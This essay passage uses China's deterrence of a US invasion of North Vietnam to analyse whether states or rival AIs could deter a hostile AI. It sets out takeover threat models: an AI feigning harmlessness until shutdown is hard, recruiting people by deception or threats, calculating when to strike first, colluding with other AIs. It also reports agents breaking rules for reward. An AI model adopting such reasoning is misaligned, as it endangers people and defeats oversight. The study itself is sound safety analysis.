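The Third Front is weaker evidence that Mao would have fought for North Vietnam. It prepared China to survive an attack on its own territory, which Mao feared even if he stayed out of the war in Vietnam. Its factories would also take years to build, which gave him a reason to avoid fighting in the meantime. Zhai tells DiIorio that Mao was "seriously prepared to intervene", which goes further than this evidence allows. His more cautious statement that an invasion would have created a real danger of war seems right.

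The Chinese support troops in North Vietnam would also have made it hard for Mao to back down if the Americans had advanced on Hanoi, especially while he was accusing the Soviet Union of abandoning its allies. According to *The Vietnam War and the Sino-Soviet Split*, both communist powers saw Vietnam as a test of their credibility as leaders. If China had let Hanoi fall after such accusations, it would have struggled to claim leadership of the world's revolutionaries.

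The Chinese troops' location limits this argument, however. Walton reports that they generally worked north of Hanoi and apparently never south of the 20th parallel. American troops could have landed near Dong Hoi or Vinh without meeting them.

### A landing in the south of the country

In 1965, a raid or landing just north of the 17th parallel probably would not have brought in the Chinese army at first. Villard's account and Mao's advice to let the Americans come inland both suggest this. Even Walton, who is the most skeptical of China's threats, says only that an invasion of a few miles, with clearly stated and very limited goals, "might not have overly excited" Beijing.

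Beijing might not have believed that American goals were limited. If the Chinese source is right, the 1963 agreement called for Chinese troops once Americans crossed the parallel, even if the crossing was small. Chinese leaders who remembered how quickly American aims had grown in Korea might have moved combat units into the northern part of North Vietnam as a precaution. American aircraft might then have bombed those units, starting a war that neither government had planned. Zhou Enlai had this kind of escalation in mind in May 1965, when he told an Albanian visitor that war tended to develop contrary to people's wishes.

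By 1967, when Wheeler's staff were working on Mule Shoe, China would have been even less likely to fight over a two-week raid. But such a raid would also have gained the United States little, so even a very small risk of Chinese entry would have ruled it out. With a gain of 2 instead of the 10 in the earlier example, and the same loss of 200 from a war with China, the raid would have been worthwhile only if the chance of Chinese entry was below 1%.

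### A march on Hanoi

An advance on Hanoi would have offered more, but at far greater risk. Historians who disagree about Johnson's caution largely agree about that risk in 1965. HistoryNet calls Chinese intervention likely if American ground forces had approached the city. Zhai sees a real danger of war. Walton thinks China would likely have tried to fight if the Americans had occupied Hanoi, Haiphong and the Red River Delta that year, even if they had left the far north in communist hands. China was then in a relatively calm period between the famine and the Cultural Revolution, and it had just promised Hanoi that its army would serve as a reserve.

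Hanoi would probably also have asked for help. Le Duan had requested volunteer soldiers in April, even without an invasion. North Vietnamese leaders distrusted China, and their officials kept Chinese troops away from local people, once blocking a Chinese medical team's effort to save a woman's life. But if American divisions had been approaching the capital, the leaders would have had little choice but to ask.

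Whether China would have fought in 1967 is more disputed. Walton believes that China was less able to fight by then and that Mao might have sought a quick settlement. Beijing and Hanoi were also quarreling. The sharpest exchanges that Westad and colleagues collected date from 1966 to 1968, when Chinese leaders suspected that Hanoi would side with the Soviet Union after the war. That suspicion gave Mao less reason to take risks for Hanoi.

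Yet the turmoil did not stop China from using its army abroad. By most accounts, Chinese troop numbers in North Vietnam peaked in 1967 itself, and the country was still unsettled when its soldiers fought Soviet troops in 1969. Zhai has also found no support for the old theory that Chinese leaders were split over Vietnam in 1965, with Luo Ruiqing wanting to do more than Mao. Mao dominated these decisions, so the chaos below him would have affected China's ability to fight more than its decision whether to fight.

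Walton himself thinks an invasion openly meant to destroy the North Vietnamese state would probably have provoked China to attempt something "at almost any time in the war". The most likely difference in 1967 is that China would have sent a smaller, less effective force, or waited longer and accepted a truce that kept a communist government near its border. Its chance of entering the war may still have been close to even.

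The chance was probably lower again by late 1968, when the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia had alarmed Beijing and Mao was beginning to consider better relations with Washington. But American leaders could not have followed these changes closely enough to plan an invasion around them. In July 1959, as the famine was taking hold, their intelligence agencies estimated that the Chinese economy would grow by 12 to 15 percent that year.

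## Whether states or other AI systems could deter a hostile AI

China could not match American power in 1965, yet its threat helped to keep an American army out of North Vietnam. An AI with no comparable rival might therefore still face something that could deter it. That depends on how closely the threats available to governments, or to other AI systems, would resemble China's. Five things made the Chinese threat work:

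1. China stood outside the war. Johnson could keep its army out by not invading the North, so he gained something by holding back.
2. It could impose a cost that was large compared with what Washington hoped to win.
3. It could survive a first blow. American bombers could have wrecked Chinese airfields and factories, but they could not have removed so large an army from so large a country.
4. Its interest in North Vietnam was visible in a shared border, repeated promises and, from June 1965, troops on the ground.
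5. Johnson and his advisers could read China's signals, and they cared about the cost.

None of this required China to be able to win.

The 17th parallel also helped China deter the United States. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI, lists seven conditions for deterrence. Three concern the line that an opponent must not cross. The deterring side must be able to describe the line and monitor it, and the opponent must be unable to take the forbidden action without crossing it. Zhou Enlai could describe the parallel in a sentence, and American divisions north of it would have been obvious.

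### Nuclear weapons

States with nuclear weapons are best placed to survive a hostile AI's first strike. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, point out that warheads are technologically primitive, that nobody can hack them directly because they are not on a network, and that seawater limits any sensor's ability to find submarines. They allow that a country with very advanced AI might still disable a rival's arsenal, perhaps by attacking the systems that transmit launch orders, but they think this is far from obvious. Frightened governments could also let more people order a launch, or build "dead hand" systems that fire automatically, but both steps would make an accidental nuclear war more likely.

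Goldstein and Salib discuss a country that has advanced AI, but a hostile AI acting for itself may not have cities to lose, as a country does. Retaliation would hurt it only by destroying things it needs, such as chips, power stations and the people who maintain them. Goldstein and Salib also consider the extreme threat of setting off a hidden nuclear stockpile to cause a nuclear winter, but that would hurt people first, because people need harvests.

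An electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere would suit the target better. Delaney's December 2025 review, *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, considers such an attack by China on the United States. Delaney reports that a few detonations are thought enough to damage power grids and electronics very widely, including data centers, and to set AI development back by years. But the pulse would also cut power to hospitals and water pumps. A government that threatened to do this to its own country would have the problem Ellsberg described in 1959, that carrying out the threat would hurt the one who made it.

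A nuclear threat becomes believable once a government expects to lose everything, but that may be too late. Before then, the stakes may look too small to justify nuclear war. Goldstein and Salib argue that the United States could not credibly threaten nuclear war over Russia's invasion of Ukraine, because Ukraine did not matter enough to Americans to risk a Russian counterstrike. A hostile AI that began by taking over a company or a small country might face no believable nuclear threat.

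### Data centers and power

Governments could also threaten the machines an AI runs on. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that the data centers used for the most advanced AI are too big and give off too much heat to hide easily underground. It adds that powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

This is a serious threat to an AI that wants to grow, but less serious for one that only needs to survive, since running a finished system takes far less hardware than training a new one. Wildeford and Delaney note in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that distributed computing is also making AI less dependent on particular sites. MIRI cites Stuxnet, a computer worm that destroyed Iranian centrifuges but probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In tabletop exercises MIRI describes, the United States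 and China regularly sabotaged each other's AI projects, but neither sabotage nor missile strikes ever halted development. MIRI admits the sample is small, and the results of a game mainly reflect what its players and designers think plausible.

Timing also makes deterrence difficult. While an AI depends on a few data centers that its makers control, a government that recognized the danger would do better to shut it down than to threaten it. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think that people could stop a hostile AI only before it became a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. An AI that understood this would have good reason to look harmless until it was harder to shut down. China similarly concealed its intervention in Korea in October 1950 by moving its soldiers in at night. If an AI behaved well,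 governments might be unable to tell whether they had deterred it or it was waiting.

Fear of a third party could protect a hostile AI, as fear of Chinese intervention helped protect North Vietnam. Suppose the AI ran in data centers on the territory of a nuclear power that did not believe the warnings about it, or that profited from it. Another country could not bomb those data centers without risking war with the host. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China attacking a nuclear-armed rival over work that looked harmless, though they think either might take the risk to prevent the other from gaining overwhelming power.

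### A conflict with no outsiders

China was outside the Vietnam War, and Johnson could hope to keep it out by limiting escalation. Of China's advantages, this is the hardest for states to reproduce against an AI that seeks control over everyone, because every state is already part of that conflict. In one way this makes their threats stronger, since a government does not have to prove that it would fight for its own survival. But an AI that expects every government to try to shut it down, whatever it does, has less to gain by holding back, because it does not expect restraint to keep any of them out.

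Rendall and colleagues describe how people and an AI could each have reason to strike first, even if both would rather cooperate, because people fear that the AI will gain the upper hand and the AI expects them to shut it down. To deter the AI, governments would have to convince it that it would keep something worth having if it held back, so they would probably have to offer it a bargain along with the threat.

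The AI might also seek control in stages, in which case states it had not yet attacked could threaten to intervene. It could try to keep them out by taking steps too small to fight over, or it could recruit them. Rendall and colleagues quote a suggestion by Lukas Gloor that an AI could send its source code to governments with "little to lose and a lot to gain" and promise to help them dominate the world. Third parties can change their minds when offered better terms, as China did between 1965 and 1972.

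### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known plan for deterrence with advanced AI is meant for governments. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed it in early 2025 and called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after nuclear "mutual assured destruction". They start from the danger that one country might build superintelligence alone. That country could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in power large enough to defeat all opponents together, or it could lose control of the system, which would endanger its rivals just as much. Its rivals therefore have reason to wreck the project before either happens.

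States could begin with covert sabotage and cyberattacks, then bomb data centers, and finally attack targets unrelated to AI. A government that expected this response would avoid the most dangerous projects. The clearest trigger would be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems develop their own successors without human researchers.

Hendrycks and Khoja stress that MAIM relies on preemption, unlike nuclear deterrence, which relies on retaliation. Rivals would sabotage a project when it looked like an imminent threat, before anyone had used it against them. The threat of sabotage could also work even if the victim never learned who was responsible.

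MAIM therefore aims to stop governments from building an AI that might become hostile, not to deter the AI itself. Once such an AI exists, the threat has failed, and sabotage becomes a way of fighting the AI. MAIM's threat is closer to China's threat against Johnson than any threat against an AI would be, because a government has cities and a budget to protect, can receive diplomatic messages, and can be fairly sure of surviving if it stops building the AI.

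Critics doubt that MAIM would deter even governments. MIRI's main objection is that it has no clear line like the 17th parallel. AI already helps with AI research, so a country could approach full automation gradually, and its rivals would have to judge its progress from outside. MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering large numbers of them in data centers. MIRI also expects sabotage to cause only delay, which is a weak threat to a government that thinks world dominance is at stake. Stronger threats would risk a general war.

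Wildeford and Delaney add that the threat of retaliation might deter the sabotage itself. In a 2018 nuclear policy document, the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, so China might prefer to risk American dominance rather than carry out the sabotage. In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, the blogger Zvi argues that each government must also believe that another takes superintelligence seriously enough to act. He worries about a real threat that nobody believes, as happened with Zhou's warning in 1950.

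Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a red line can deter without being precise. American generals have said they might answer a very destructive cyberattack with nuclear force, without specifying how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. They add that limited sabotage early on would show a rival where the line was, and they expect a recursion to take months or years, which would leave time to respond. The Vietnam case only partly supports their argument. China's vague warnings did not stop the bombing, and its threat was most effective where it was most specific.

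Delaney estimates how likely the plan is to work, with China as the saboteur. He thinks there is about a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. If so, he puts the chance at 60% that China would act strongly enough to delay American AI by at least six months, and then at 60% that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about 25%. The inputs are personal judgments and less independent than the multiplication assumes, since China is less likely to act if it expects the Americans to escalate. Delaney also notes that Washington might suspect a bluff because China has issued many "final warnings" and done little.

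Even if MAIM worked, it would probably only gain time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that progress in algorithms and chips does not depend on large data centers in known places. As algorithms and chips improve, developers will eventually be able to surpass today's most advanced AI without large sites that others could bomb.

### The argument that deterrence fails

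*Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), written at the American nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, argues that deterrence "might not make sense" against a powerful AI outside human control. It gives three reasons, some stronger than others.

The first objection is that deterrence needs an opponent that can perceive threats, weigh costs and change its behavior, and that an uncontrolled AI is unlikely to have the necessary incentives. But an AI able to endanger a state could surely understand a threat, perhaps better than Truman's officials understood Zhou's. It would not need human fears to be deterred. Generous and colleagues themselves call it self-preserving, so it has at least one thing to lose, and an AI with almost any goal would want to keep the means of pursuing it.

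Their argument about incentives is stronger. Mazarr and colleagues found that intensely motivated attackers can be impossible to deter. An AI that expects people to delete or retrain it anyway has little to lose by attacking, so it might attack even with a small chance of success.

The second reason, and the best of the three, is that sanctions, legal liability and even military force may lose their effect once an AI can copy itself, manipulate information, and secure its own computing power or energy. A government can destroy one data center and leave copies running in a dozen others. But the argument applies only after the AI has secured its own resources, because until then it would depend on machines that other people own and power. Even afterwards, its copies would still need electricity and replacement chips, and each data center it lost would reduce what it could do. Copying therefore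 protects an AI from destruction much better than from a loss of capacity, and that loss might matter a great deal to an AI with large ambitions.

Generous and colleagues also write that the promise of retaliation cannot coerce such an AI and that the usual signals may be irrelevant to it. They give no separate argument for this, and it follows only if the first two reasons hold. They argue more convincingly elsewhere, about human attackers, that retaliation deters only those who think they might get caught, and that AI could make cyberattacks and slow-acting biological weapons very hard to trace. A hostile AI could exploit this at least as well as a government could. In 1965 it would have been clear whose army had crossed the 17th parallel, but Wildeford and Delaney ask whom a country would punish if a swarm of AI agents with no clear operator attacked it.

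Secrecy can also weaken deterrence, which works only if the opponent knows about the threat. Generous and colleagues complain that developers train AI on the very methods people use to detect malicious behavior, which they compare to handing an adversary war plans, and they want these methods better protected. A government could announce what it would do and hide how, as navies do with submarines, but an AI would then have to judge whether the threat was real.

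These points suggest that deterrence would be unreliable against an AI that had already spread, mainly because it could hide and might have little to lose. Threats might still affect a hostile AI, especially while it depended on a few vulnerable sites.

### Rival AI systems

Another AI system might fit China's role better than a state would. It might not be involved at first in a conflict between people and a hostile AI. It could act as quickly as the hostile AI, and copies of it on another company's or country's machines might survive an attack. It would also have an obvious interest in the outcome, because a hostile AI that controlled the world's chips and electricity would control what every other system needs to run.

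A weaker system's ability to do enough harm to deter a stronger one would depend partly on how far behind it was. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a small lead in AI may bring no decisive strategic advantage even if a big one would. In their example, a competitor at capability level 30 could dominate opponents at level 15, although no single step up was decisive. They are writing about competing countries, but the argument applies equally to competing AI systems. Theft and imitation of models would tend to keep the gaps small. If AI began to improve itself very rapidly, the leading system might pull away before any other could threaten it. Until that happened, a weaker system could deter the leader by making victory too damaging to be worthwhile, even if it could not win itself.

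Rival AI systems might join forces instead of deterring each other. They would have most reason to do so if people threatened both of them, if neither could win alone, and if they could agree on how to divide the gains. They would also have to trust each other to keep the agreement. AI systems that could inspect each other's code might find this easier than governments do, though inspection might not reveal what a system intended to do later.

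A shared enemy does not always keep partners together. China and the Soviet Union both armed North Vietnam, but they ended up fighting each other, and China then sought better relations with the United States. A rival AI might likewise switch to or from the human side if its current partner seemed more dangerous than the other side, or if the other side offered more.

A balance between AI systems would not necessarily protect people either. One system could oppose another's bid for control without aiming to protect anyone else. People would be safer with a powerful AI that reliably acted on their behalf, but building one requires the same kind of control that developers would have failed to achieve with the hostile AI. Rendall and colleagues add that even an AI that shares its designers' aims might not keep them if it had to compete with powerful systems that did not share them.

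There is some recent evidence that AI agents will act together without permission. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, agents built by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, investigated how the agents behaved and collaborated, and published a report in August. Rendall and colleagues cite the report as evidence that AI systems already knowingly break rules to get reward.

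The incident is poor evidence of how rival systems would behave, because one developer had built all the agents and was running them in the same test, so they had no obvious conflict of interest. Systems from competing companies or hostile governments would have different owners and instructions, and some might have orders to watch the others. They could still be more alike than their owners expected, since developers use similar methods and much of the same training data. A better test would give agents from different developers conflicting goals, let some of them break the rules, and see whether the others joined in, stood aside or tried to stop them.

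## What might restrain an AI that no one could deter

A hostile AI with a decisive strategic advantage might hold back even if no state or other AI system could hurt it enough to change its plans. It might need people, doubt its own strength, gain more from trade than from war, or not want to do harm. Most of these reasons weaken as the AI grows stronger.

### Dependence on people

For now, people run the power stations, make the chips and repair the data centers that an AI needs. If an AI killed those people before machines could replace them, it could win a war against humanity but then shut down because no one was left to maintain what it runs on.

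How long this dependence would last matters to a larger dispute over whether AI could defeat humanity without superintelligence. A well-known argument is that it could, through numbers. Training a system takes far more computing than running it, so whoever trained the first human-level system would already have the hardware to run a huge number of copies. If training takes 10³⁰ operations and one copy needs 10¹⁴ operations a second, the training hardware could run about 300 million copies for a year, more than 100 times the number of people in the American armed forces and reserves. The inputs are rough guesses for a system built around 2036.

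Each copy of the AI could do whatever a skilled person can do remotely. The copies could earn money, rent more hardware, and recruit people by paying, deceiving or threatening them. Like rebels before a civil war, most would behave well until they could act together. By then, some might be running on hardware nominally owned by their human allies, so the authorities could not simply unplug them all.

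The main reply is that AI copies on rented servers depend on the economy they would be attacking. A war that broke up trade would stop deliveries of fuel, spare parts and chips, and power grids might fail within days without people to run them. An army of AI copies would need a working industrial country, whereas the insurgents in South Vietnam could fight with very little outside supply.

Defenders of the original argument answer that chips and solar panels can last for decades, so a few copies of the AI with some solar panels and remote-controlled robots could keep running on salvaged parts. They could build more robots and eventually set up a crude chip industry that did not have to make a profit. Nobody knows whether robots could do this without human factories to supply them, and an AI that was able to wait would have little reason to risk its existence on the attempt.

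The supply problem is a good reason to doubt that an AI would start a sudden, destructive war soon after reaching human level. It is a much weaker reason to doubt a slow takeover that left the factories running. An AI that needed workers could pay or threaten them, so its dependence gives it a reason to keep people alive but not to leave them in charge. That dependence also ends once machines can do the work, which will happen sooner if companies automate power stations and chip factories.

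### Uncertainty

An AI might have a decisive strategic advantage without knowing it. Johnson acted on his own estimate of the risk from China, and an AI would also act on what it believed. It could suspect that governments had hidden weapons or a way to shut it down, or wonder whether they would wreck their own power grids to stop it.

An AI might not know its own strength either. In *Will AI and humanity go to war?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein (2025) argues that AI capabilities are unusually hard to measure. Test scores do not show how likely an AI is to win a war, AI systems often behave unpredictably in unfamiliar settings, and people and AI have never fought a war that could serve as evidence. Goldstein is mostly concerned with human misjudgments, but an AI would also have no such war to study.

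Doubt of this kind can favor either waiting or attacking at once. Suppose an AI thinks an attack today would succeed with 90% probability, and that a year of preparation would raise this to 99%. It would wait if waiting were safe, but people might discover it or build a rival during that year. Waiting is better only if the chance of that is below about 9%. If the chance is 5%, waiting succeeds about 94% of the time, but if it is 15%, waiting succeeds only 84% of the time.

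An AI that is unsure what defenses already exist has reason to wait, because it can use the time to investigate them, but uncertainty about what people will do next gives it reason to strike early. Rumors of secret weapons might therefore make a hostile AI hesitate. But if governments searched urgently for it or rushed to build a rival, they could convince it that it was running out of time.

Even when uncertainty makes the AI wait, it uses the time to prepare. It could also test its opponents with small steps, as Johnson did when he extended the bombing gradually and watched how China reacted.

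### A deal that both sides prefer to war

War destroys things that both sides want, so there is usually some way of dividing them that both would prefer to fighting. The political scientist James Fearon started from this idea when he set out the bargaining model of war in 1995, and Goldstein applies the model to people and AI.

In Goldstein's example each side has a 50% chance of winning, and war would destroy 20% of the resources in dispute. If those resources are worth 100, the winner gets 80, so each side can expect 40 from fighting. Any peaceful split that gives each side more than 40 is better for both.

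Wars still happen, partly because the two sides may disagree about who would win. If the AI thinks it has a 90% chance of winning, it expects 72 from war and will not accept less. If people think they have a 50% chance, they will not accept less than 40. The two demands add up to 112, but there is only 100 to divide. Goldstein thinks such disagreement is especially likely here, because AI is hard to measure and many people may never take it seriously as an opponent. Each side also has reason to bluff.

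Shifting power is the other main problem. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the resources are worth 100 now and another 300 in later years. People have an even chance of winning today, so fighting now is worth 160 to them (half of 400, less the 20% that war destroys). If they wait, their chance falls to 10%, and a later war would be worth only 24. The AI, by then much stronger, would have no reason to offer them more than that. Even if it gave them the whole 100 today, they would end up with only 124, so they would rather fight now. The AI could anticipate this and attack first. Both sides would be better off if the AI could commit to sharing the later gains, but nobody could hold it to that promise.

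Goldstein adds that people and AI may lack the obvious stopping points that help enemies limit a war. He quotes Schelling's list, which includes rivers, shorelines and "even parallels of latitude". The 17th parallel was one such point in Vietnam. An AI spread across data centers inside human cities has no border of its own, and it may have no civilians whom people could spare in return for the AI sparing theirs. Goldstein suggests giving AI systems a physical territory, perhaps Antarctica, to create a border.

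The model offers much less hope once one side is far stronger. The table extends Goldstein's example, again with 100 to divide.

| AI's chance of winning | Destroyed by war | AI's expected gain from war | People's expected gain from war | Most that people could get in a deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 40 | 40 | 60 |
| 99% | 20 | 79.2 | 0.8 | 20.8 |
| 99% | 1 | 98 | 1 | 2 |

A deal exists in every row, but peace saves exactly as much as war would destroy. If an AI could win quickly and cleanly, it would save almost nothing by making peace, and it could take nearly all of that small saving by making one offer and refusing to negotiate. Goldstein himself excludes this case. He compares it to people stepping on anthills, where models of strategic conflict don't apply because the stronger side loses so little by fighting.

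Two percent of a very large total might still be enough for people to live well. But people left in peace might build another AI to challenge the first, so the first AI would probably insist that they give up advanced AI research. People who agreed would have little left to bargain with later.

### Legal rights and trade

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose to make peace more valuable by giving AI systems some of the legal rights that companies have. Under current law, an AI is its developer's property. If the AI's goals overlap with the developer's by 40%, the developer will want to replace it with one whose goals overlap by 80%. An AI that can foresee this has reason to resist, and its resistance gives people more reason to shut it down.

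The basic game is a prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory. If both sides leave each other alone, each gets 3,000. If one attacks and the other does not, the attacker gets 5,000 and the victim gets 0. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack, although both would have preferred peace.

Salib and Goldstein reject two simpler solutions. Threatening to punish the AI adds little, because it already expects people to shut it down. The AI would also have little reason to trust a legal right not to be shut down, because people cannot credibly promise to keep honoring it as the AI improves. They also argue that such a right mostly moves value between the two sides without creating any.

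They propose instead that AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for harm. A contract not to destroy each other would be useless, since nobody would be left to sue if one side broke it. But people and AI could make billions of small bargains, such as trading computing power for a cancer cure. Each bargain leaves both sides a little better off, and the prospect of many more gives each a reason to let the other survive.

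In the game, trade raises the value of peace. If that value rose from 3,000 to 6,000 for each side, neither would gain by attacking a peaceful partner, which yields 5,000. A side that expected to be attacked would still do better to attack, because it would get 1,000 instead of nothing. Trade makes peace possible, but each side still has to trust the other not to attack. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that these rights are "not a panacea".

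Their proposal is meant for AI that is only moderately powerful and is harder to apply to one with a decisive strategic advantage. They expect people to remain useful for longer than many suppose because of comparative advantage, which means that even someone who is better at everything can gain by leaving some work to others. Suppose an AI can use an hour of computing to produce either 100 units of research or 10 repairs, while a person can do one repair in an hour. The AI gives up 10 units of research for each repair it does itself, so it gains by paying a person anything less than that to do the repair.

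This shows that trading with people is better for the AI than ignoring them, but not that it is better than taking what they have. If the land and electricity that support one worker could run a machine that did two repairs an hour, the AI would gain more by seizing them than by trading. Courts prevent such seizures among people because the state is stronger than any of the parties, but no court would be stronger than this AI.

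*Against Coercion* (2026) offers a reason why even a superintelligence might respect such a bargain. It proposes that AI systems should own their computing resources and the numbers that encode what they have learned, and argues that they would want the system of rights partly for protection against each other. That reason could hold for several AI systems of similar strength, but an AI that nothing could hurt would not need protection. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026), which would combine rights with fair procedures for shutting an AI down, concedes that success depends entirely on both people and AI accepting what they would have to give up. The stronger an AI becomes, the more its acceptance depends on its own choice.

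### Values and commitments

An AI might also hold back because of its values or commitments. The closest study, *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), is about governments. It asks how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not destroy them if AI gave it a decisive strategic advantage. The aim is to remove the rivals' reason to attack before the United States gains that advantage.

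The main difficulty is that an aggressive government would make the same promises as a restrained one. Spending money to show good intentions does not distinguish them, because the aggressive government would spend it too. It has even more to gain from being left alone until it is strong enough. A penalty for breaking the promise works better, but only if it exceeds what the aggressive government expects to gain by domination. Patell and Guest consider, for example, keeping a large share of American AI chips in a foreign country that could destroy them if Washington attacked anyone. They admit that a country with such an advantage might take the chips back by force.

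All of this applies at least as strongly to an AI, since one that was only waiting for an opportunity to act would also behave well. Penalties would not restrain it, because by assumption nobody could impose them. Patell and Guest hope that rivals who are unsure of American intentions will need only modest evidence to stay calm. That would be useful if Washington really did mean to hold back, but a hostile AI would benefit from the same willingness to be reassured.

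They also suggest appointing officials with a record of restraint and giving Congress more say over the use of force. Neither suggestion applies to an AI, which has no officials to appoint and no legislature to consult.

Their most ambitious idea is to guarantee that an attack is impossible, for example with AI systems that refuse to help with one no matter who gives the order. This kind of guarantee may suit an AI better than a government. Nobody can train a president to be incapable of ordering a war, but developers do train an AI's goals and could try to build in a refusal to kill people or take control from them.

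Patell and Guest acknowledge several obstacles. Training does not always produce the behavior that developers want, and outsiders would find it very hard to check whether it had. An AI that helped build its successors would have to pass the refusal on to each of them. Making an AI's principles permanent would also be dangerous if they turned out to be badly chosen.

If the AI is hostile, its developers have already failed to some extent, though not necessarily completely. An AI could want power over people and still be unwilling to kill them, or keep its promises because it valued keeping them. Such values would restrain it even when nobody could enforce anything, and they would not automatically weaken as it grew stronger. But Patell and Guest point out that a government's intentions can change as overwhelming power comes within reach, and an AI's values might change too, through further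 training or changes it made to itself. People would have no reliable way to predict whether they would.

### What held Washington back besides China

Elections, budgets, allies and limited aims also restrained Johnson, and some of these have a counterpart in an AI.

Elections have almost no equivalent for an AI. While a company still controls an AI, its managers can object to what it does, and copies of the AI might conceivably disagree with one another, but neither is much like having to face voters. Voters may be a weak restraint even on governments. Patell and Guest doubt that Americans would punish a leader at the polls for breaking a promise to a foreign enemy if the country seemed to benefit.

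An AI would face a limit somewhat like a budget, because computing power it uses on a war is not available for anything else it wants to do. But Johnson had to ask Congress for money and could expect a debate, while an AI that controlled its own hardware would not need anyone's approval. It might also expect victory to bring it far more computing power than it had used.

Allies could restrain an AI for as long as it needed them. Its human collaborators could threaten to stop renting it servers, much as Harold Wilson could urge Johnson to reconsider bombing the oil depots. This is another form of dependence, and it would end at about the same time as the others.

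Limited aims might restrain an AI that no one could deter. Washington could get what it wanted in South Vietnam without conquering the North, and an AI might similarly want something it could get without ruling everyone. The usual objection, which Goldstein accepts, is that more power and resources help with almost any goal. That is true, but a small benefit is not always worth the trouble. Washington would have benefited from a friendly government in Hanoi too, but decided that it was not worth a much larger war. That war, however, would have been expensive even if China had stayed out. An AI that could take control with almost no effort or loss might do so for even a slight benefit, unless it also had some objection to taking control.
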